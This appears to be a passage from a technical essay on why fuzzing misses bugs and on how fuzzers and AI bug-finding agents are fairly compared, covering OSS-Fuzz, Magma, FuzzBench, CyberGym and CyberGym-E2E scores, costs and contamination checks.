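Fuzzing misses some bugs even when the builds work and coverage is high. Some of these bugs need a huge input or one exact value, and others take too long to appear. The memory error in Poppler that took 12 hours to demonstrate involves a 32-bit counter that tracks how many parts of the program are using an object. After about 4.3 billion increments, the counter wraps round to zero, and the program can release memory it still needs. A fuzzer that stops each run after 10 milliseconds would need runs more than four million times as long to trigger this error.

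The order in which code runs can also matter. Most fuzzers record which transitions between blocks of code an input triggers, but not the order of those transitions. GitHub gives the example of a program whose plugins all change the same variables. Two inputs that run the plugins in different orders may leave the program in different states, even if they trigger the same transitions. A fuzzer that has already saved one of these inputs will discard the other because it triggers no new transitions. Some fuzzers can record more context, but they then have many more combinations to explore.

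Other code runs only when something outside the input fails, such as a memory request or a network connection. Changing the bytes of an input file rarely causes these failures, so testers have to simulate them.

Bugs can also go unreported or unfixed after a fuzzer has triggered them. ClusterFuzz usually ignores a crash that it cannot reproduce, and reports it only if it keeps recurring. Ding and Le Goues classed 13 percent of the reported bugs as unreliable in this way, and 86 percent of those had no verified fix when they collected their data. Some bugs instead crash the program so often that the fuzzer cannot reach the code behind them. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix these, compared with 4 days for other bugs.

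Many security flaws do not cause a crash. Keller and colleagues compared the types of crash that OSS-Fuzz reports with the types of published vulnerabilities in the same projects. They found no matching crash type for missing permission checks, faulty logins, weak encryption or commands injected through user input. A fuzzer can detect such a flaw only if somebody writes a check that defines the wrong behaviour and stops the program when it occurs.

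Only 9.2 percent of the OSS-Fuzz reports in this comparison matched the type of a published vulnerability in the same project. The figure is a share of OSS-Fuzz's reports, so it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities fuzzing misses. It also depends on which bugs get published as vulnerabilities, and few of the bugs OSS-Fuzz finds are. The matching was also rough. It found no counterpart for vulnerabilities that exhaust a computer's resources, although timeouts and memory exhaustion are among the problems OSS-Fuzz reports most often. The list of missing types is more informative than the percentage because it shows which vulnerabilities a clean fuzzing record does almost nothing to rule out.

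### New harnesses, old bugs

If the main obstacle is often a missing harness, adding harnesses to old code should expose old bugs. Google's work on AI-written harnesses comes close to a natural experiment of this. Google announced the project in August 2023 and released its software in January 2024, when the harnesses were increasing coverage in 160 projects. By November 2024 they had increased coverage in 272 C and C++ projects, reaching more than 370,000 previously uncovered lines, an average of about 1,360 per project. The model had earlier failed to produce any working harness for some other projects.

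The 26 new vulnerabilities from this work include the OpenSSL flaw CVE-2024-9143, which lets a program write outside the permitted memory. The Hacker News (2024) reports a severity score of 4.3 out of 10 (medium) and notes that the flaw could crash an application or let an attacker run code. A flaw can thus sit in critical software for some twenty years without being especially dangerous. The harnesses had probably uncovered more than 26 vulnerabilities, since Google expected others among results it had not yet reported.

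In these projects, the code and the fuzzing service had been in place for years and the harnesses were the main change, so the new harnesses probably exposed the bugs. Google reported no comparison that gave the old harnesses the same additional computing time, but after so much earlier fuzzing, running them a little longer probably would not have found the bugs.

A larger dataset supports the same conclusion. Görz and colleagues compared the week before and the week after more than 6,000 harness updates, most of them made by people. OSS-Fuzz found significantly more bugs per changed line of code after an update, with a burst in the first few days. The percentage of code covered hardly changed, so measuring coverage alone would have missed the benefit. However, developers often update a harness while rewriting the program, and the rewriting itself introduces bugs. Counting bugs per changed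 line only partly corrects for this.

"Heavily tested" therefore describes a particular piece of code under particular harnesses better than it describes a whole project. Sometimes it applies only under certain settings, as the second harness for the cJSON function showed. When an AI system finds a bug in a function that no harness has ever called, the project's years of fuzzing are no evidence that the bug was hard to find. An ordinary fuzzer with a new harness might have found it in an afternoon. The find may still be valuable to the software's users, and spotting a neglected function is a useful skill.

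OSS-Fuzz is also becoming a less reliable measure of what testing achieves without AI, as AI systems write more of its harnesses and repair more of its builds. Zhao and colleagues worked with Google to try out FuzzMedic's repairs alongside the software that writes harnesses, though so far only as an experiment. If OSS-Fuzz misses a bug in 2026, a model may also have tried and failed to expose it.

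### What to check before calling code heavily tested

Most of the facts needed to judge the phrase are public.

| Fact | What to find out | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment date | How long the faulty code and the fuzzing have overlapped | The history of the project's files in the OSS-Fuzz repository |
| Working builds | Whether builds failed for long periods, or individual harnesses disappeared | OSS-Fuzz's build-status page and build logs |
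| Harnesses | Whether any of them can reach the faulty code with the settings that the bug needs | The source code of the harnesses |
| Coverage of the affected function | Whether the fuzzers executed the faulty lines | The daily coverage reports |
| Sanitizers | Whether any sanitizer in use would stop the program at this kind of error | The project's OSS-Fuzz configuration |
| Input and time limits | Whether the input that triggers the bug is small and fast enough | The fuzzer's settings and the proof-of-concept input |

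The coverage report should predate the bug's discovery, because developers may add a harness once they know about a bug. A high coverage percentage also needs checking. Görz and colleagues describe how a project's sample files can cover 80 percent of the code by themselves while the program rejects every mutated file because an integrity check fails. The fuzzer then tests almost nothing beyond the samples, even though the reported coverage is high. A very small corpus is a warning sign of this problem.

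If a proof-of-concept input is available, an engineer can test this more directly by rebuilding the project as it was before the discovery and passing the input to the existing harnesses, after converting it to the form they expect. If a harness crashes with the reported error, it could reach the bug but the fuzzer had failed to generate the right input, so the fuzzing record is a fair measure of how hard the bug was to find. If none does, the engineer can check whether a missing harness, a sanitizer or a limit was the reason.

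## How to compare bug-finding tools fairly

A tool that finds a bug another tool missed may be better, or it may have had more time, better seeds or more luck. Most new fuzzers come with an experiment in which they beat an older one, and reviews from 2018 and 2024 found serious faults in many of these experiments. The rules that researchers drew from these faults also apply to tests of AI agents, which raise further difficulties, mainly about cost.

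### How the winner can change

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers and found problems in every evaluation. They compared AFL with AFLFast, a newer variant, on five programs to see whether the problems mattered. They generally ran each fuzzer at least 30 times per setting, for 24 hours each time.

If each fuzzer is run only once, chance can make the worse one look better. On nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. But over 30 runs, AFL's median was 448 and AFLFast's was 1,239. More than half of the 32 papers did not report the number of runs, which Klees and colleagues infer was one.

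Those medians come from runs that used an empty file as the seed, or starting input. With a small valid program as the seed, the medians fell to 23 for AFL and 24 for AFLFast, a difference that could easily be chance. The seed had an even larger effect on results for FFmpeg, a video program. Starting from an empty file, AFL found a median of 382.5 crashing inputs, while AFL without coverage feedback found none. Starting from a valid video, AFL found 102 and the version without feedback found 5,000.

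The time limit also changed which tool led. In another test on nm, with three sample files as seeds, AFLFast led AFL by 4 crashing inputs to 0 after six hours, but AFL led by 14 to 8 after 24 hours. Both leads were too large to put down to chance.

All these figures count crashing inputs that AFL considers unique. Klees and colleagues compared such counts with actual bugs in cxxfilt, which decodes the names of C++ functions. They built 812 later versions of the program and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each to see which code change stopped which crash. Nearly all the inputs traced back to nine bugs. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL but only slightly more bugs per run. If the two fuzzers were equally good, a gap in bugs that large would still appear about 7 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff for significance. Klees and colleagues concede that luck,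 seeds and time limits might have affected their results less if they had counted bugs throughout.

### One bug, many stack traces

Deduplication means deciding which crashes come from the same bug. AFL uses a crude rule that treats a crash as new if the run took a branch that no earlier crash took, or skipped one that all earlier crashes took. A better method compares stack traces, which list the function running at the time of the crash, then the function that called it, and so on. Testers often treat two crashes as the same bug if the top three entries match.

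Suppose the faulty copying in the note parser happens in a function called copy_text. Only read_note calls it, and four other functions call read_note to open a file, show a preview, search and import. The top three entries then have four different versions, so the software reports four bugs. These could appear in a headline as four vulnerabilities, although adding a single check on n fixes them all. Without a sanitizer the count could be higher, because the program might keep running and crash later in whichever function next uses the overwritten memory.

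Comparing fewer entries can cause the opposite error. If the software compared only the top entry, it would count the four crashes as one bug, but it would also merge them with any unrelated bug that crashes in copy_text.

On cxxfilt, grouping the crashing inputs by their top three entries produced 595 groups, 66 times the number of bugs. About 16 percent of the groups mixed crashes from different bugs, so a tester who kept one input from each group could have thrown away the only evidence of a bug. The method did much better in a 2022 study. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) tested ten fuzzers on 24 programs. Software reduced 341,595 reports to 409, and two engineers then reduced these to 235 bugs. An automatic count can therefore be less than twice the true number of bugs or dozens of times that number, and no standard discount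 corrects it.

### Repeating published experiments

In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023, most of which appeared after Klees and colleagues had published their advice. They found that 63 percent used no statistical test and another 15 percent used one with five or fewer runs, which may be too few for the test to work. The usual test, Mann–Whitney, uses only the order of the results. With three runs of each of two fuzzers, there are 20 possible orders, counting only which fuzzer produced each result. In two of them, all of one fuzzer's results beat all of the other's. Equally good fuzzers would produce one of those two orders 10 percent of the time, so three runs can never give a significant result at the 5 percent level, however large the gap.

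New bugs found in real software were not a dependable measure either. Schloegel and colleagues looked up 339 CVEs that 35 of the papers claimed. Developers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43 percent and ignored 20 percent. Another 11 percent were invalid, and the details of the rest were not yet public.

They also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims. These cases show how a comparison can mislead, but not how often fuzzing research fails in general, because the researchers chose papers whose experiments had caught their attention.

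| Fuzzer | Weakness in the comparison | Result of the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| MemLock | The authors had lowered a memory limit for one program, which the paper did not mention | MemLock found the claimed crashes in that program only with the lower limit |
| DARWIN | No baseline isolated the effect of its method for choosing mutations | A version that chose at random did about as well |
| FuzzJIT | The rival, Fuzzilli, was probably an outdated version | FuzzJIT covered 2 to 12 percent less code than Fuzzilli, where the paper had claimed 16 to 33 percent more |
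| EcoFuzz | The paper counted paths instead of branches | EcoFuzz covered fewer branches than AFL on all three programs tested |
| FishFuzz | The measuring build favored inputs that only FishFuzz saved | Its lead over AFL++ on cxxfilt shrank from 8.4 to 1.7 percent |

In a sixth case, browser developers had rejected all seven vulnerabilities the paper claimed to have found in their current JavaScript engines. Peer review did not reliably catch such problems. DARWIN's paper had won an award, and reviewers had certified MemLock's software as reusable.

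### FuzzBench and Magma

Shared benchmarks take some of these choices away from researchers. Google's *FuzzBench* (2020) announced a free service that runs competing fuzzers on the same real programs, many of them from OSS-Fuzz. FuzzBench mainly measures coverage, which is how much code each fuzzer's inputs execute. A separate machine checks this every 15 minutes, using the same measuring build for every fuzzer. This prevents the kind of bias that helped FishFuzz. FuzzBench can also count bugs, but it has no list of them in advance, so someone has to sort the crashes afterwards.

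*Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) put 118 real bugs that developers had already fixed back into seven widely used programs. The current version has 138 bugs in nine programs. Some other benchmarks use artificial bugs, which fuzzers tend to find too easily. Next to each bug, Magma adds a small check that records whether an input has reached the faulty code and whether it has triggered the fault. In the note parser, a file with n set to 5 reaches the bug and a file with n set to 17 triggers it. The bug counts as detected only if the fuzzer also registers the failure, for example because a sanitizer stops the program. Magma can therefore distinguish a fuzzer that searches badly from one that searches well but fails to detect the bugs it triggers. It also removes the need for deduplication, because each check belongs to one known bug.

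The drawback is that the list includes only bugs somebody has already found, so a tool gets no credit for finding a bug that all existing tools miss.

### Does the fuzzer with the best coverage find the most bugs?

FuzzBench mainly measures coverage, which is useful only if coverage is related to finding bugs. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman tested this by running each of ten fuzzers on each program 20 times, for 23 hours each time. Coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found, but the fuzzer with the best coverage was often not the one that found the most bugs.

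They compared the two rankings with a score that is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For n fuzzers, the score is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. If two rankings of four fuzzers differ only in that first and second place are swapped, and third and fourth, the score is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The rankings by coverage and by bugs scored 0.49. Even where one fuzzer was significantly ahead of another on both measures, the measures picked different winners on 10 to 15 percent of programs.

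Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, suspected that the bug counts were partly to blame. They split the benchmark programs into random halves and ranked the fuzzers on each half. The two halves agreed strongly when fuzzers were ranked by coverage, but when they were ranked by bugs, the halves agreed only weakly on FuzzBench and moderately on Magma. On FuzzBench, coverage in one half predicted the bug ranking in the other half better than bug counts did. Bugs are rare, so a few lucky finds can change a ranking. In the 2022 experiment, the ten fuzzers found no bugs in 7 of the 24 programs.

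Coverage is therefore a better measure for comparing fuzzers than the 2022 result suggests. It is not very useful for comparing a fuzzer with an agent, because an agent can find a bug by reading the code and confirm it with one run, which executes very little of the program's code. That comparison has to count bugs, and a small lead is meaningful only if the test includes many bugs in many programs.

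### The same rules for agents

Like fuzzers, agents vary from run to run. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of finding a particular bug on each attempt, two identical agents with one attempt each will get different results half the time. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for fuzzers. Running a large model that many times is expensive, but one run is not enough to tell whether a new agent is better or just luckier.

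An agent also needs to be compared with two kinds of baseline. One is a current fuzzer with the same code, harnesses, seeds and sanitizers, which shows whether finding the bugs required an agent. The other is an earlier model in the same scaffold. If a company changes the model and the scaffold together, nobody can tell which caused the improvement. Similarly, DARWIN's original experiment could not show whether DARWIN's method for choosing mutations had helped.

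The tools being compared should run on the same machines and start with the same information. Telling an agent which harness reaches a bug, or which recent change introduced it, removes much of the search. If the bugs are already public, an agent with internet access may look up the fix.

The budget has to include everything that went into the result. Schloegel and colleagues found four papers that did not count the extra time the new fuzzer spent analyzing the program or preparing its seeds. An agent's budget should likewise include any map of the code made by another model, any harness written beforehand, and searches that found nothing. Human help counts as well, whether an engineer steers the agent or filters out its false reports.

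### When dollars and hours give different winners

Suppose an agent and a fuzzer search the same library for a day, each on one machine that costs $0.50 an hour. The agent also costs $15.50 an hour in model fees. The agent finds nine bugs and the fuzzer finds six, so the agent finds more bugs per hour.

However, the agent's day cost $384 and the fuzzer's cost $12. For $384, the fuzzer could run on 32 machines for the same 24 hours. If each doubling of the machines adds one bug, in line with the pattern Böhme and Falk found, the five doublings from one machine to 32 would add five bugs. The fuzzer would then find eleven bugs in total, more than the agent found.

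Now suppose the library had no harness. The agent wrote its own during its day, but the fuzzer needs an engineer to write one, which takes four hours at $84 an hour. That uses up $336 and leaves $48, enough for four machines.

| Budget for each tool | Agent | Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours on one machine | 9 bugs | 6 bugs |
| $384, with a harness already available | 9 bugs | 11 bugs |
| $384, including the cost of a harness | 9 bugs | 8 bugs |

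The numbers are invented, but anyone comparing tools does have to choose between these budgets. The second row is the relevant one for a project that OSS-Fuzz already covers well, because the harnesses exist, and the third is the relevant one for neglected code. Model prices also change, so a result in dollars goes out of date unless it is published with the number of tokens used, the units of text that model providers charge for.

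Actual budgets can be far larger. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) repeats an estimate of about $1.2 million in model fees for an OpenAI search that found 948 bugs in Linux. At the machine price in the example, that would pay for 2.4 million hours of fuzzing, or 274 years on one machine.

### How published AI comparisons measure up

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) follow several of these rules in *FuzzingBrain V2*. They tested their agent system on 40 known bugs from the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition held by the US defense research agency DARPA. They capped each search in minutes and dollars, published the time, tokens and cost for each bug, and measured the effect of removing parts of the system. FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the bugs. The competition's winner had found 29, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, found 26.

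The systems did not compete on equal terms. For each bug, Sheng and colleagues gave FuzzingBrain V2 the one harness and sanitizer that could expose it, whereas the competition teams had to work through many combinations. Claude Code got the same hint, plus up to two hours of human guidance per bug. A full budget would have to include that human time.

None of the seven systems compared with FuzzingBrain V2 was a plain fuzzer. Yet an ordinary fuzzer running in the background of FuzzingBrain V2, with seeds written by a model, found 21 of the 36 bugs, one of them within a second. The same fuzzer might have found many of them without a model. The published results also show only one outcome per bug. The 40 searches cost $1,785.60, so running them ten times would cost about $18,000. Successful searches cost an average of $19 on recent code changes and $35 on whole projects, but the cost per bug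 found was about $50 including failed searches.

*From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) keeps the model the same and changes the software around it. PDFuzzer, a fuzzer for the JavaScript engines in PDF readers, uses a model for part of the work and then generates 3 to 20 test cases a second. In the baseline, the model writes every test case, taking a minute or more for each. Depending on the model, PDFuzzer cost $61 to $92 in fees and the baseline cost $76 to $175. The comparison shows the value of PDFuzzer's design over one simple way of using a model, but not over an ordinary fuzzer.

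Groß's count of the vulnerabilities that Big Sleep and Fuzzilli found in V8 uses a strong fuzzer as its baseline and removes duplicates carefully, but it compares two services in everyday use, on a single program and over one six-month period. None of these three comparisons gives an agent and an ordinary fuzzer the same budget, so they cannot show which finds more bugs for the money.

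## Benchmarks built from bugs that fuzzers already found

Magma contains 138 known bugs. OSS-Fuzz has found tens of thousands and saves the inputs that trigger them, so its records offer much more test material. The CyberGym benchmark uses these records to test AI agents on 1,507 tasks from 188 projects. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *CyberGym* that it is over seven times larger than any other cybersecurity benchmark for agents. Anthropic reports CyberGym scores for its Claude models, as do the developers of the Kimi and GLM models.

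### How a fixed bug becomes a task

Researchers can reuse an old bug only if the old code still builds and crashes as it did years ago. ARVO, a 2024 dataset by Mei and colleagues, packages OSS-Fuzz bugs in Docker images, self-contained software environments that run the same way on different machines. ARVO doesn't include tasks or scoring. Wang and colleagues built 1,368 tasks from its bugs and added 139 from more recent ones. The bugs in their combined set date from January 2017 to April 2025.

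The researchers next look for the change that fixed each bug. OSS-Fuzz's records show only the day a crash stopped, so the researchers run the saved input on versions from that day, halving the range each time as ClusterFuzz does when it dates a bug, until they find the change that stopped the crash. The code just before that change becomes the vulnerable version, and the code just after it the fixed version.

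The developers' note on the change usually explains what was wrong. A language model, GPT-4.1, rewrote each note as a short description of the bug, without describing the repair. It also discarded bugs whose notes were too vague or covered several fixes. Two of the researchers checked 150 bugs the model had kept and 150 it had discarded. Six of the kept descriptions had too little information to locate the bug, and ten of the discarded bugs would have been usable.

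An agent passes a task if it produces an input that makes a sanitizer stop the vulnerable version but not the fixed one, so no person has to judge the result. For the note parser, any file that overruns the 16-byte space passes, even if it doesn't resemble the one OSS-Fuzz saved. A file that triggers a different bug, such as one in the search function, fails because it crashes both versions.

The rule can still reject a correct answer if the developers' fix was incomplete, because an input that triggers the right bug by a route the fix missed also crashes the fixed version. The agent can't detect this because it sees results only from the vulnerable version and has instructions to stop at the first crash.

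### How much the description helps

CyberGym has four levels of help. At level 0, the agent gets the vulnerable code and a way to run files on the compiled program. Level 1, the standard test, adds the description of the bug, which has a median length of 24 words. Level 2 adds the sanitizer's report of the original crash, with function names and line numbers. Level 3 adds the fix and the fixed code.

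GPT-4.1 solved 3.5 percent of the tasks at level 0, about 9.4 percent at level 1, and more still at levels 2 and 3. In one successful run at level 1, the description included the name of a function that reads MNG images and explained that the error occurs if a certain block of the file is shorter than five bytes. The agent searched the code for the function's name, found a sample image among the project's tests, altered it, and triggered the error on the second try. Knowing which function to look at matters because the median project in CyberGym has 387,491 lines of code.

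The standard score therefore measures how well an agent reproduces a bug from a description. This is useful because public reports often lack a working input, and Wang and colleagues cite a study in which human experts needed about five hours per bug. But a claim that an agent can find bugs needs results from level 0 or a similar test.

### From 18 percent to over 80

In the first tests on all 1,507 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, solving 17.9 percent in a scaffold called OpenHands. GPT-5 solved 22.0 percent of a random sample of 300 tasks when it could reason at length, and 7.7 percent with minimal reasoning. Agents had at most 100 steps per task, and a full run cost about $3,000, or $2 a task. Agents did worst on bugs where OSS-Fuzz's own input was long, succeeding only about 10 percent of the time when it exceeded 100 bytes, as it does in two thirds of the benchmark.

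These results are now of historical interest.

| System | Developer | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands (2025) | Anthropic | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 81.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 83.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI | 85.6% |
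| MDASH, a system of several models | Microsoft | 88.45% |
| TrendAI's system | TrendAI | about 97% |

Developers reported most of the later figures themselves, and some are public only through secondhand sources. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, *CyberGym*, gives the scores for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and states that each model had one attempt per task. LLM Stats' *CyberGym* lists Mythos Preview. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* covers OpenAI's results of June 2026, and a wiki page, *CyberGym Benchmark*, covers Microsoft's. The highest figure is derived from what the security company TrendAI claimed in August 2026, that its system was more than 12 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

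The rise comes partly from the systems built around the models. MDASH, whose scaffold includes specialized agents that debate findings and construct inputs, scored five points more than Mythos Preview did by itself. TrendAI credits its result to the system around the model and says that 30 percent of its proofs used no language model. TrendAI is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible because a fuzzer had already found every bug in the benchmark. An ordinary fuzzer also found more than half of the bugs discovered in the tests of FuzzingBrain V2.

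CyberGym is now little help in determining which of the leading models is best. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are 1.3 points apart, or about 20 tasks. With one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, two equally good models could easily differ by 2.7 points. The research organization Epoch AI notes that scores were near the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare these two models, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Some of the remaining CyberGym tasks may also be faulty. If 4 percent of the descriptions lack the information needed to locate the bug, as the check of 150 suggests, about 60 tasks have this problem.

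### Crashes in versions that developers had fixed

While attempting the standard tasks, the agents in the 2025 tests produced 759 inputs that crashed the fixed version. Each counted as a failure under CyberGym's rule, but Wang and colleagues examined them because a crash in supposedly fixed code means there is either a different bug or a gap in the fix.

The 759 inputs came from 60 projects and may include many duplicates, because many models and scaffolds attempted the same tasks. Only 35 still crashed the newest version of their project, presumably because developers had since fixed or replaced most of the faulty code. The researchers traced these 35 inputs to nine bugs that nobody had reported, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days.

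They also found 18 incomplete fixes. GDAL, a library for map data, crashed on damaged JPEG images because it had not supplied all the error-handling functions that another library expected. The maintainers needed three changes to repair this. An agent tested on the version with only the first change produced an input that crashed GDAL in the same place. For such cases, the researchers replaced the benchmark's fixed version with the first fully repaired one.

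The published totals differ. The paper's introduction gives 10 new bugs and 17 incomplete fixes, and CyberGym's website also gave 10 new bugs, but the paper's detailed account gives 9 and 18. The detailed figures are probably right, because the paper reports 34 new bugs overall and 25 of those came from a separate search, which leaves 9. Both pairs of numbers add up to 27, and one of the 18 incomplete fixes still affects the newest version of its project, so the researchers may have moved one case from new bugs to incomplete fixes.

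### An open search of 431 projects

The separate search ran under level 0 conditions, with no description and no target, on the newest versions of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, which have 1,748 harnesses in total. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 7 zero-days (bugs unknown to the maintainers). GPT-5 caused 56 crashes and found 22 zero-days. Both models found four of the same bugs, so the total was 25 distinct zero-days.

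All 34 new bugs were in projects that OSS-Fuzz supports, so even the models of 2025 could find bugs that continuous fuzzing had missed. Most were of two fairly harmless kinds that usually just crash the program. Thirteen were null pointer errors, in which a program tries to use an address that points to nothing, and 11 exhausted the memory reserved for function calls, typically because the input was too deeply nested. Only one was a write outside the permitted memory. At the time of the paper, developers had fixed 10 of the bugs, and 4 had received a CVE number.

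The search that found 22 bugs was not compared with a fuzzer. At the 2.19 percent rate for long-enrolled projects, daily fuzzing would find new bugs in about nine of the 431 projects each day. Many of those bugs would be recent or harmless, but 22 is not obviously more than the service finds in an ordinary week.

Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability, because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 both on the benchmark and in the open search. With only two models, the rankings would agree half the time by chance.

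### CyberGym-E2E: finding a bug without a description

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, removed the description and made agents do the whole job, from finding a bug to fixing it. Their benchmark has 920 tasks from 139 projects. The agent works inside the project's build environment, with a budget of $10 and 90 minutes. Its answer then goes through four stages, and it must pass each one to reach the next:

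- S1: the agent's input crashes the vulnerable version.
- S2: the agent's patch stops that crash.
- S3: the patched program still passes tests written by the project's developers.
- S4: the patch also stops the crash caused by the input that OSS-Fuzz saved.

The tests for S3 were the hardest part to prepare. An agent located and built each project's tests, and a human expert checked that they covered the affected code. The expert rejected 26 percent of the candidates that reached this stage.

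In a separate patch-only test, agents receive OSS-Fuzz's input and the crash report and must repair the bug. The newer models' results were as follows.

| Model | Patch only | S1 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

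Nearly every agent that found a bug could also fix it, so most failures happened at the search.

GPT-5.4 passed S3 in about 606 tasks but S4 in only about 204. In most of the other 400 or so, it had found and fixed a different bug. The instructions do not specify which bug to look for, and an old version of a large project contains many. If the old note parser also had a bug in its search function, an agent that found and repaired it would pass the first three stages, but the 22-byte file would still overrun the 16-byte space, so the agent would fail S4. A few agents may also have found the intended bug and repaired it too narrowly. Shi and colleagues saw some patches that only added a check at the point of the crash and left the underlying fault in place.

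Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) counts the other bugs as successes, arguing that the agent did nothing wrong because the task never named a target. The newsletter comes from the authors' research center and also promotes ExploitGym, a test of exploiting known bugs. Its argument is fair to the agent, but counting any bug makes S3 easier than it looks, because an agent can pass by finding whichever bug in the old code is easiest to find. The 920 tasks also include 92 versions of Ghostscript, 73 of GNU Binutils and 67 of FFmpeg. One long-lived bug may be present in dozens of these versions, and an agent that finds it each time passes S3 each time. Without deduplication across tasks, the number of different bugs behind the 65.9 percent is unknown.

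The models are closer together at S4, which is stricter. GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22 points at S3 but by less than 2 at S4, and the smaller lead could be chance. However, S4 penalizes an agent for finding a real bug that is not on the list. A score between the two that counted the different bugs each model found across all the tasks would be more informative than either.

### What a $10 limit measures

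Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 37.9 percent at S3 with a $10 limit to 62.6 percent with no cost limit. It costs much more per token than the other models, so $10 covered less work. The effect is clearest for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which Shi and colleagues tested at several budgets on an earlier set of 615 tasks. It passed S3 in 0.4 percent of tasks with a budget of $1, 11.0 percent with $5, 19.2 percent with $10, and 34.1 percent with no cost limit. More than half of its runs reached the $10 limit before they finished.

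With a $10 limit, Opus 4.5 came third, behind GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Without the limit, it beat both of their $10 scores, but neither of them was run without the limit. The capped ranking is the relevant one for a project with a fixed budget. The uncapped result is a better estimate of the most a model can do, but even this may be too low, because Opus 4.5 was improving at least as fast in the last half hour as in the previous one. It had passed 13.9 percent of tasks after 30 minutes, 23.2 percent after 60 and 34.1 percent after 90.

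The scaffold also affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed S3 in 10.6 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 5.4 percent in OpenHands, which reads whole files and so uses its budget faster. CyberGym's early scores came mostly from OpenHands, so they may have understated what 2025 models could do.

### Could the models have memorized the answers?

The bugs, their fixes and often the inputs that trigger them are public, so a model may have seen them in training, a problem known as contamination. Both benchmark papers tested for this by comparing a model's results on bugs disclosed before and after its training cutoff. A model that relies on memory should do worse on the later bugs.

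| Model | Benchmark | Earlier bugs | Later bugs | Number of later bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CyberGym | 11.9% | 12.5% | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | CyberGym | 9.7% | 5.6% | 142 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | CyberGym | 7.7% | 8.0% | 113 |
| o4-mini | CyberGym | 2.4% | 2.8% | 142 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 limit | CyberGym-E2E | 19.4% | 18.8% | about 69 |
| GPT-5.2, $10 limit | CyberGym-E2E | 21.7% | 13.0% | about 46 |

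(The last two counts are estimates that fit the published percentages.) None of the differences is statistically significant, and both papers conclude that memorization had no strong effect. Four of the six models did about as well on later bugs as on earlier ones, or slightly better. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 each solved about 40 percent fewer of the later bugs, and the samples are too small to rule out a real drop.

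GPT-4.1 solved 133 of 1,365 earlier bugs and 8 of 142 later ones. The difference is not significant at the usual 5 percent level, but it would have been if the model had solved only 6 of the later bugs. If memory had doubled the model's success rate on earlier bugs, its true rate on later ones would be 4.9 percent. It would then solve 6 or fewer of them, allowing the test to detect the effect, only about 46 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true rate would have to fall to about 3.3 percent, a third of the rate on earlier bugs. The actual results are compatible with anything from a one-point advantage on later bugs to a seven-point advantage on earlier ones.

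The test could not have detected memorization in o4-mini. The model solved so few bugs of any age that the result would not have been statistically significant at the 5 percent level even if it had solved none of the later ones.

These checks also provide no evidence about the high scores of 2026. CyberGym's newest bug dates from April 21, 2025, and Shi and colleagues give May 2025 as the cutoff for Opus 4.5. Every bug in CyberGym therefore predates the cutoff for that model and for any model with a later one. Wang and colleagues also argued that consistently low scores suggested the models were not recalling answers, but this argument doesn't apply to models that solve over 80 percent of the tasks.

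Testing on newer bugs can reduce the risk of memorization. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) uses ARVO bugs newer than those in CyberGym. In 60 tasks, the agent has to crash the vulnerable version without any description of the bug, and in another 56 it has to patch a known bug. All models run in the same simple scaffold. On November 5, 2026, a model called Wonder led with a combined score of 80.36 percent, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 77.98 percent. Good results on new bugs are evidence against pure memorization, but the combined score includes patching, which is the easier task. With only 116 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

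Low scores on CyberBench should also be interpreted carefully, because Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.36 percent under one listing and 74.58 percent under another marked "CVP". GPT-6 Astra came 45th out of 48 with 41.07 percent and took only about four minutes per task. Refusals probably explain much of both results. If so, the scores reflect the developers' safeguards more than the models' skill.

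### Scores without solutions

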